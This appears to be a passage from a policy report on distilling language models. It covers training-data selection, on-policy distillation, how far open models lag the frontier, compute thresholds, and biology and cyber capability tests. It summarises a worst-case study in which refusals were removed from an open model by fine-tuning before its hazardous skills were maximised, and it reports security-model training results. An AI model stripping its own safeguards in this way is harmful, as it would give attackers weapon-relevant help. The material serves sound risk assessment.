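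The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on a thousand examples drawn at random from the cleaned pool gave 36.7% on AIME, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% and took 394 processor hours. The test has only 30 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the full set and the chosen thousand runs from −13 to +20 points, and more data could still help considerably. Only about 54% of the chosen traces ended in a correct answer, but Muennighoff and colleagues kept the others because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

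Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, selected their training data even more strictly. They began with tens of millions of problems, removed those that a small mathematics model could solve, and then kept only those that R1 and other strong models often failed, which left 817. They collected solutions from human experts, R1, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student and versions of Qwen, and kept those with the clearest structure and the most checking. The student, again Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reached 57.1% on AIME. In a separate test on 500 of the problems, training on the best-written solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst-written ones.

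Ye and colleagues had strong models attempt a large number of problems to select the 817 training examples. None of that computation is part of the student's training run, so a regulator who counted only the fine-tuning would count almost no computation.

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) compares several students of this kind and adds its own. All the students in the next table started as a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. DeepSeek used the base model, while the academic groups used the Instruct version. The Bespoke students come from Bespoke Labs, a data company that used R1 traces. OpenThoughts-114k is a public set of R1 solutions from the project behind Guha, Marten and colleagues' *OpenThoughts* (2025), but Ye and colleagues trained and tested the student listed here.

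| Source of the examples | Number | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct version, tested by Muennighoff and colleagues) | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| None (same model, tested by Ye and colleagues) | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Bespoke | 1,000 | 46.7 | 92.6 | 57.5 |
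| Bespoke | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| Reinforcement-learned teacher | 17,000 | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek | 804,745 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The AIME scores in the first two rows differ by ten points even though they are for the same model, so small differences between laboratories' results mean little. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the model one attempt at each problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged its score over 16 attempts.

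Ye and colleagues blame the poor result for OpenThoughts-114k on unfocused problems. That explanation seems incomplete, because the same model reached 93.0% on MATH-500 after training on 17,000 of R1's solutions, but supposedly only 80.6% after training on 114,000. The testing method may be partly responsible, because Ye and colleagues always took the most likely next token on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a setting that DeepSeek had found to cause repetition in models that write long answers. The OpenThoughts-114k result is therefore weak evidence that large datasets do harm.

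The teacher for the 17,000 examples in the seventh row was a small Qwen model. It received each problem with its solution, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for explanations that helped another small model. Its student did at least as well as the one trained on 17,000 of R1's traces, although the difference on AIME is only one problem. If the result replicates, a developer could replace a very large teacher with a small one and a set of solved problems, and a rule that counts the teacher's compute would count only a small amount.

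The most striking small-data score comes from *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025), which trained NTele-R1-32B-Math on a small selected set of traces. The model scored 81.9% on AIME 2024, higher than R1, and 95.2% on MATH-500. But it appears to have begun as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on 800,000 examples. The teacher for the new traces was QwQ-32B, which again taught better than R1 or the largest Qwen3 model. A rule that covered only the last teacher would miss R1's contribution.

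### New ability or old

Researchers disagree about why so few examples work. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the trillions of tokens in the base model's pretraining data already include a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning merely activates what the model learned from it. Ye and colleagues turn this idea into a hypothesis with two conditions: the base model must already have the relevant knowledge, and the examples must show how to use it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also interprets the thousand-example result as evidence that the ability was latent in the pretrained weights.

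Ye and colleagues tested the first condition by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same size and design as its successor but was pretrained on less and lower-quality mathematical text. It scored 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH-500, while the newer model scored 57.1% and 94.8%, so the examples alone weren't enough. This also helps explain the failures of 2023, when Gudibande and colleagues had to work with much weaker base models.

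The experiment doesn't settle the dispute, though, because a student model may need strong mathematical ability to learn from reasoning traces and still learn something new from them. The usefulness of wrong traces is better evidence for latent ability. A student can hardly learn correct mathematics from solutions that fail about half the time, but it can learn to keep trying, check its work and start again.

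However, scores on AIME, the hardest test, keep rising with more examples. The Bespoke student's score rose from 46.7% to 63.3% when its training data grew from 1,000 to 17,000 examples, and DeepSeek's student reached 72.6% with 800,000. Reinforcement learning reached 47.0% after five million attempts, and one would expect a higher score if all of that ability had already been present in the base model.

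That 47.0% is close to what 1,000 examples achieve. A plausible explanation is that a small dataset and reinforcement learning both draw out roughly what a 32-billion-parameter base model can already do, and that a large dataset from a strong teacher adds to it. The LIMO score of 57.1% fits this explanation less well. Nobody has tested it properly by training one base model on datasets of a few hundred to a million examples from one teacher and evaluating every result the same way.

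Even the latent ability may have come from another model, if the base model's pretraining data included reasoning traces. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for one reinforcement learning run because it came out before OpenAI's o1, the first widely known model to reason at length. The resulting model scored nearly three times as high on AIME as the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B, so a model can develop some of this ability without having seen such traces.

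What a regulator should measure depends on whether distillation draws out ability the student already has or adds new ability. If a few hundred traces mainly draw out existing ability, almost any competent teacher will do, and the teacher's compute is a poor guide to the student's ability. Evaluators would then need to fine-tune an open base model before judging it, because anyone who downloads it can do the same for a few dollars. If students instead gain new ability from large datasets, both the teacher's strength and the number of examples it supplied matter. The evidence suggests that both happen, and that most of the gain at 32 billion parameters comes from the first thousand examples.

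### On-policy distillation

A teacher's solutions don't show a student how to continue after its own mistakes, so on-policy distillation has the teacher score the student's text instead. *Finding the Evidence* (2026) calls this the dominant way to teach small models to reason, and one round of training works as follows:

1. The student receives a problem $x$ and writes a solution $y$.
2. The teacher reads the solution and computes, at every position, how likely it would have been to write the student's token.
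3. Each token gets a score that compares this probability with the student's own.
4. The student's parameters change so that tokens with high scores become more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

The score in step 3, which *Muted Distillation* (2026) calls the token's advantage, is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_S(y_t)}$$

Here $\pi_T(y_t)$ is the probability that the teacher gives the student's token, given the preceding text, and $\pi_S(y_t)$ is the student's probability for the same token. In the earlier example, the teacher gives Canberra 95.0% and Sydney 4.7%. Suppose the student gives them 30% and 60%. If the student writes "Sydney", the score is $\log(0.047/0.60)$, or about −2.5. If it writes "Canberra", the score is about +1.2. Once the two models agree, every score is zero and learning stops.

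Averaged over the student's own choices, the negative of this score is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_i \pi_S(i)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(i)}{\pi_T(i)}$$

Hinton's loss weights each term by the teacher's probability, which pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. The loss here weights each term by the student's probability instead, so it heavily penalizes the student for favoring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, but only lightly for ignoring some of the teacher's alternatives. That suits a small model, which can learn one good way to solve a problem.

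On-policy distillation resembles reinforcement learning in which the teacher supplies the rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a 6,000-token solution one score for its final answer, whereas the teacher scores each of the 6,000 tokens. The student also learns from problems it fails on every attempt.

On-policy distillation can work with very few training problems. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) trained students on just eight selected hard problems and nearly matched the results of training on a full dataset in four teacher-student pairs. Eight randomly chosen problems worked less well. The student writes new solutions each time it is given a problem, so eight problems can supply a lot of training text. In one pair, the teacher was the student after further reinforcement learning, which makes the student's task easier than learning from an unrelated model. Still,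 limiting the number of training problems would do little to restrain this method.

The method can also fail to teach students when to stop reasoning. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) used a Qwen3 teacher with 8 billion parameters and students with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion. It gave no reward for correct answers, so the marker that ends the reasoning was scored like any other token. A student learns to stop only if the teacher would have stopped at the same point, and the teacher may not stop there if the student's solution is confused. The researchers therefore tracked how often students finished their reasoning separately from how often they were right.

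For a closed model, the main obstacle is again access to the teacher's probabilities, but this method can work with fewer of them than Hinton's loss requires. Some developers estimate the divergence at each position from only the token the student wrote, because the full calculation takes too much memory. That estimate requires only one teacher probability per token, so an API that returned the probabilities of tokens in user-supplied text would be enough if the two models shared a vocabulary. A company that wants to protect a closed model has good reason not to offer such an API.

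### From solving problems to using tools

In most of these experiments, the student writes an answer to a single question. An AI agent works over many turns, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Skill at reasoning doesn't automatically carry over to such work. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter students distilled for reasoning on a range of agentic tasks. DeepSeek's model scored 0.5 out of 100 overall, and OpenThinker3-7B, from the OpenThoughts project, scored 0.6.

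SWE-agent-LM-7B, a model of the same size trained for software engineering, scored only 3.0 overall, but it scored above 15% on two of the tests where the reasoning students scored close to zero. Models with 32 billion parameters and training in agentic work scored between about 20 and 35 overall. Size explains part of that difference, and not all of these models learned from a teacher. DeepSeek's student may have failed because its training data consisted mostly of single questions and answers. As with the trivia test in 2023, students improved at what their examples covered.

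Developers have responded by distilling trajectories, which are complete records of a teacher's commands, the computer's responses and the teacher's next steps. Software runs the teacher in an isolated environment and often checks whether the teacher finished the task. The student then learns, through supervised fine-tuning, to reproduce the teacher's side of the record. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), researchers assembled about 490,000 computer-terminal tasks and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate the solutions. They adapted nearly half from existing sets of math, code and software problems and synthesized the rest. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) used about 430,000 trajectories, most of them from GLM-5.2, covering software engineering, terminal use, search and office work.

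Both of these teachers have open weights, but closed models also serve as teachers. *SWE-Next* (2026) trained students on 3,700 selected trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, of at most 40 steps each. The researchers fine-tuned on eight Nvidia A100s. If every trajectory were the maximum length they allowed, the dataset would contain about 120 million tokens, less than 3% of the text that DeepSeek used for its students. A small laboratory can therefore collect trajectories from closed agents.

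Here too, a model's skill at a task is separate from its value as a teacher. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) sets out a way to measure teaching value. It trains the same Qwen3 students on solutions from each of four teachers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and uses only tasks that all four teachers solved. Differences between the students therefore can't come from one teacher having solved harder tasks.

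*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) instead keeps the teacher fixed and changes how the developer builds the trajectories. Developers usually have the teacher attempt to repair a software bug many times and keep the attempts that pass the tests. The paper's method uses the known correct repair to help construct and select better trajectories. To check whether extra computation explained the gain, the researchers spent the same processor time on four times as many additional attempts by the teacher, but the usual method still did worse. Two students with the same base model and teacher can therefore differ in agentic skill because one developer prepared the examples more carefully, and neither the student's training compute nor the teacher's would reveal the difference.

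## Released models: how closely small open models follow the frontier

Training experiments can isolate what a teacher adds to one student, but regulators also need to know how soon an ability that first appears in a closed frontier model reaches a model that anyone can download and run. Researchers usually express this as a lag, the time between the first frontier model reaching a given score and the first open model matching it. The lag reflects everything that improves open models, including distillation.

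### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI compared frontier models with open models that can run on a single high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The small models it listed have 4 billion to 33 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, 33 billion parameters need 66 gigabytes, about twice the card's memory. The largest models therefore fit only after quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits and reduces their size to about 17 gigabytes at four bits.

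Epoch AI concluded from four measures that the best small models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Two of the measures, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice exams, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. The third is an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that combines several tests. The fourth, LMArena, rates models by having people choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. The table below pairs the top small model on each measure with the first frontier model in Epoch AI's data to score at least as high.

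| Measure | Best small model, July 2025 | Score | First frontier model at that level | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 74% | o1, December 2024 | 75% | 7 months |
| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 82% | o1, December 2024 | 84% | 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 53 | o3-mini, January 2025 | 55 | 6 months |
| LMArena | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 1,382 | o1, December 2024 | 1,398 | 8 months |

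How far a distilled model lags behind the frontier can depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, released in January 2025, matched the GPQA Diamond score of OpenAI's o1-mini four months after o1-mini came out. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on stored knowledge, it only matched GPT-4o, which was then eight months old. In May 2025, DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, one point below the January model four times its size.

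The estimated lag also depends on which score is used. Epoch AI lists 48% on GPQA Diamond for DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student, while DeepSeek reported 59.1%. The student was about eight months behind the frontier at its release based on the lower score, or about four months based on the higher one. Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer than the lag in benchmark scores.

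Epoch AI had not updated this comparison by late October 2026, but its later data allow a rough estimate. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In the May 2026 data, Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model released that February, scores 144.9. The first frontier model listed at or above that score is OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, with 147.3. That puts the small model about ten months behind the frontier, although uncertainty in its score could change this estimate by several months either way.

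The lag is similar on GPQA Diamond. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a technical report from Meta (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu et al., 2026), reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 85.7%. Google released that model in April 2026, about nine months after xAI's Grok 4, the first model in Epoch AI's earlier data to score higher. The best small-model score on this test rose by almost 12 points in nine months, but the lag didn't shrink. Both new estimates fall within the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found in 2025.

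They also predate the newest small models. In November 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab released a 26-billion-parameter open model that can run on a laptop. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the highest score for any open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. But a ranking among small models doesn't show how far they lag behind the frontier, and GPQA Diamond is becoming too easy to measure that lag well.

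### Open models of any size

The leading open models are closer to the frontier than the small ones, but they are very large. Amazon Ergo, the best open model from a US company in early December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, the parameters would fill 550 gigabytes and need 18 of the gaming cards in Epoch AI's comparison.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models of any size trailed the frontier by an average of three months on the ECI. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. The average gap in points also rose, from about 7 to 8, but the lags in months are easier to compare because the scale seems to have changed. Epoch AI likened the earlier 7-point gap to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which are less than 3 points apart in its 2026 data.

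*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, based on a different index, from Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. These figures compare public releases, and companies may have had equally capable private models earlier.

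Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the time open models take to match leading closed models halves with each era. They divide recent history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. This took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview, and 4.8 months in the era of agents, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. Three eras are limited evidence for a trend, and the result depends on which closed model they measure from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open models needed six months to pass it.

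The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, puts the best open model 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks in October 2026 and about 7 months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September. A general index can therefore understate the lag for a particular dangerous skill.

Although these models are large, training them may not take much compute by regulators' standards. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The original GPT-4, from 2023, was above it at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, yet it scores only 126 on the ECI, compared with 148 for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 also roughly equals Grok 4, which came out half a year earlier and which Epoch AI speculatively puts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 86 times as much. A model can therefore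 match an earlier frontier model while staying below a threshold that the earlier model far exceeded, whether or not distillation is the reason.

### Public and private benchmarks

Most lag estimates rely on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can find online. Developers may train models on those questions by accident, or on very similar tasks on purpose. The best open models of 2026 were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, compared with 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks.

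These figures come from about 110 comparisons on eight private and nine public benchmarks. Each comparison counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross a given score threshold. The thresholds are usually five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and R1, released on January 20, 2025, crossed several of the same thresholds, so each of those comparisons gives a gap of 4.3 months. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

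Several problems could exaggerate the gap between open and closed models on private benchmarks. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes degrades a model's performance. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics benchmark, and another private benchmark exposes its questions to closed models through their APIs. Evaluators also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

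Even so, the difference fits what some users report. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software around it and largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks. The private figures cover open models of all sizes, so they can't simply be added to the lag for small ones. If small models are even more closely tuned to public tests, as Epoch AI suspects, their true lag could exceed a year.

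### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leading developers' compute can keep up with them. It considers three ways to do so: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs (distillation). It finds distillation the most promising and tentatively estimates that it can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The savings can be much larger for narrow abilities.

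The evidence for narrow abilities comes from the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained without distillation would need several times as much pretraining compute to match their scores on GPQA Diamond, and at least a hundred times as much to match them on a mathematics test. But learning from a teacher probably explains only part of the gain in mathematics, since DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run, which had no teacher, came within three points of distillation on MATH-500. Much of the reduction in compute may therefore come from training a model to reason at length, whatever the method.

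DeepSeek trained these students only on text, not on the teacher's token probabilities, which makes the example more relevant to closed models. Epoch AI incorrectly describes the students as having learned from those probabilities.

For broad capabilities, Epoch AI looked for cases where a cheaper model kept about 95% of the original performance across many subjects. It relies on two examples:

- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, roughly a sixfold saving in compute. Distillation was only one part of the training process, and Epoch AI treats six as an upper limit on its contribution.
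- OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough to suggest that they have several times fewer parameters than the full-size models from which, Epoch AI assumes, OpenAI distilled them. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

The second example looks weaker on Epoch AI's own index, where GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 mini scores 145.6. GPT-5.4 scores 156.1 and its mini version 148.7, a difference nearly as large as the average gap between the best open models and the frontier. Human voters may not notice what a small model has lost, just as crowd workers in 2023 mistook ChatGPT's style for its ability. The two examples also measure different things, since one concerns training tokens and the other parameters.

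Epoch AI cautions that distillation works less well as the student shrinks, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of ability. It adds that distilled models may be unusually well tuned to benchmarks, and that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts. It also thinks developers probably still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

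Despite these weaknesses, "several-fold" is a plausible estimate. Busbridge and colleagues' scaling law, fitted to controlled experiments in a very different setting, gave compute savings of two to three times for a student with a good teacher. A fourfold saving would let a student trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP perform like an ordinary model trained with 10²⁵. The larger savings on narrow mathematics tests may not carry over to hazardous skills, because mathematics has easily checked answers and plenty of practice problems.

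### Other reasons small models improve

Small models would improve even without distillation, partly because developers are training them for longer. Epoch AI found that the number of training tokens per active parameter in open models had grown about threefold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models were training on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law recommends for the best use of training compute. Developers accept the extra training cost because a small model is cheaper to run. The extra training counts toward a compute threshold, since every additional token adds to the total compute.

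Better data or a better design can improve a small model without adding parameters. Inkling 2 Mini, for example, passes each token through its middle layers three times, which increases the computation per token. Thinking Machines Lab tested the idea on a research model that can vary the number of passes. With one pass, the model could handle tasks that take people 16 seconds without writing out its reasoning. With three, it could handle tasks that take people 37 seconds. Extra passes did not help on tests of factual knowledge, which depends mostly on the number of parameters. DeepSeek's small distilled models had a similar weakness, so strong reasoning combined with poor factual knowledge does not prove that a model was distilled.

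A shrinking or steady lag doesn't show how much distillation contributed. Measuring its contribution would require versions of the same model trained with and without a teacher, using the same data and compute, and developers rarely release such pairs. Few disclose their teachers at all, and some may have reason not to, since several companies have been accused of training on closed models without permission.

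### A small model with a known teacher

Meta's Muse Glimmer is the clearest current exception. According to its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), it was released in August 2026 and distilled from Muse Spark, a closed frontier model. Meta designed the model, which has about 30 billion parameters, to work as an agent on a single consumer graphics card. Anyone may download and modify it under the Apache 2.0 license.

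Abtahizadeh and colleagues describe distillation at almost every stage of the student's training. Meta recorded the 256 highest logits for each token while pretraining the teacher, Muse Spark, so it didn't have to run the teacher again to obtain them. The student learned to match these logits for the first 95% of its own pretraining, then trained on the actual text for the last 5% to correct the bias from leaving out the rest of the vocabulary. Later it learned from Muse Spark's successful attempts at reasoning and tool-use tasks, which Meta had saved from the teacher's reinforcement learning runs. On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning followed.

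Meta's tests compare the result with two open models of similar size:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.7 | 89.2 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 51.2 | 36.9 | 50.2 |
| TerminalBench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 |
| MCPAtlas (tool use) | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
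| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 65.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 |

Muse Glimmer is far ahead on tool use, but Qwen3.6-27B clearly beats it on command-line tasks and on operating a computer. The comparison can't show what Muse Spark contributed, because the rivals have different designs and data and may have had their own teachers. But Abtahizadeh and colleagues report that on-policy distillation worked better than reinforcement learning alone for a model of this size. It is less clear whether the distillation during pretraining helped. Busbridge and colleagues' law predicts little benefit from a teacher when a student trains on trillions of tokens, though Muse Glimmer is larger than any student they tested.

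Other developers have disclosed teachers for small open models, mostly from earlier generations. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, partly by on-policy distillation from larger ones. The 14-billion-parameter version scores 60% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data. DeepSeek put both teacher and student in the name of its 8-billion-parameter model from May 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

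Even when a developer discloses the teacher model, a regulator may lack the numbers a rule would need. Meta planned to train Muse Glimmer on about 550 tokens per parameter. The standard approximation for training compute, $6ND$, puts its pretraining between 2 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on which parameters are counted. That is less than a third of the European threshold. Epoch AI lists the teacher, Muse Spark, with a score of 155 on the ECI, close to the frontier when it was released in April 2026, but does not estimate its training compute.

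## Safety tests: dangerous capabilities and safeguards in distilled models

Governments worry about capable models mainly because they could help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Most of the evidence that distillation works comes from mathematics. Making a weapon depends more on stored facts and hands-on experience than mathematics does, so it isn't obvious that a small student model would learn to help with weapons as easily.

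### Biology and chemistry

SecureBio, a nonprofit, writes tests of the knowledge that laboratory biologists use. One covers routine molecular biology, another covers work with dangerous human pathogens, and a third covers troubleshooting in virology. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for CWM, a 32-billion-parameter open model built for coding, and three larger open models:

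| Model | Molecular biology | Human pathogens | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 33.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% |
| CWM | 32.7% | 31.2% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 38.5% | 33.2% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.8% | 39.4% | 27.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.4% | 48.1% | 40.7% |

CWM roughly matched the experts. Meta judged it safe to release because other open models already did as well or better. Under that standard, each release raises the level against which developers compare the next one.

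Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model whose teacher is known to be Meta's Muse Spark, did better. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares it and eleven other models with Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter open model. The lowest score among all thirteen was 43.2% on the molecular biology test and 48.3% on a newer version of the pathogen test, so Muse Glimmer scored at least that much on each. In molecular biology, it therefore beat CWM, a model of about its size, by at least ten points and came within about 16 points of the best open model of any size, which scored 59.3%. A small student can hold a good deal of the relevant knowledge, though how much of Muse Glimmer's came from Muse Spark is unknown.

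These tests measured the models as released. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues estimated what a skilled attacker could make of it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had machine learning expertise and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They first removed the model's refusals by further training, which left its general ability intact. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser.

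OpenAI compared a modified version of gpt-oss-120b with o3, a closed model it had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The modified gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by one point on one internal biology test and trailed it on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points higher than an updated DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High.

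OpenAI had also roughly halved several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss-120b's pretraining. Wallace and colleagues expected this to weaken the model's performance in biology, but after similar training to remove refusals, it did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Reducing the amount of data on hazardous subjects may therefore do little to limit what a model learns about them.

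Written tests are a poor measure of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work. OpenAI tried to measure it better by asking scientists with doctorates to write troubleshooting questions about protocols they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. Reflection AI instead gave 20 people without a science education five hours to plan, on paper, the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a much stronger open model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for most of the difference. The participants did no laboratory work, and both models are far larger than the student models discussed here.

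Such trials are increasingly needed because the British government's AI Security Institute has found that AI now helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. No comparable study of a small distilled model seems to exist. Chemistry has received even less attention. CWM answered 64.6% of the chemistry questions in a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the lowest score of Meta's four models, but recalling facts is very different from making a chemical weapon.

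### Cyberattacks

Hacking is more like mathematics, because software can check whether an attack on a test program worked. *CyberFactory* (2026) used such checks to turn records of real software vulnerabilities into training examples. Its student, OpenAegis, is a Qwen 3.5 model trained on verified examples of finding and repairing flaws. On CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, OpenAegis succeeded 58.1% of the time within an hour. The original Qwen model scored 29.6%, and two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7, scored 43.3% and 51.7%.

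The teacher also had written instructions on how to analyze a vulnerability. OpenAegis was never given them, but it learned to work in a similar way. A student can therefore learn from a teacher that has expert guidance, and do better than the teacher's performance without that guidance would suggest.

Distillation also improves very small models, though from a low starting point. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) used on-policy distillation from a larger open model to train a 4-billion-parameter student for security work. The test breaks 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, into 171 smaller tasks. The student solved 36 of them (21.1%), compared with 13 (7.6%) for its base model. Building the whole system took about 314 GPU-hours, which a small company can easily afford. Larger models from the same developer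 still did much better, with the 30-billion-parameter model solving 40.9% of the tasks and the 800-billion-parameter model 56.1%.

OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss-120b better at hacking was much less successful. Wallace and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, but the rise in its score on professional-level challenges could be due to chance. They also tried distilling successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3 and saw no improvement. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches, and it had already received extensive training in using tools. A teacher's solutions seem to help most when they demonstrate a specific skill the student lacks.

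Long attacks are harder than single challenges. The modified gpt-oss-120b couldn't complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. CWM and the three larger models in Meta's comparison failed to take over any of ten practice machines, even though Meta told them which kinds of flaw to look for and supplied the result of any step they missed.

The strongest open models now get much further. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the closed frontier on 70 short tasks. It was nearly seven months behind on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

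*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments, found a similar gap. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given initial access. But neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 built a complete exploit in any of 41 tasks, while leading American models did so in 20. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That would fit the idea that student models learn separate skills before they learn to combine them, but less reinforcement learning could produce the same pattern. There are no results for small distilled models on attacks of this length.

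### Whether refusals survive

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it. A student model may not learn its teacher's refusals, and it may lose those its base model had.

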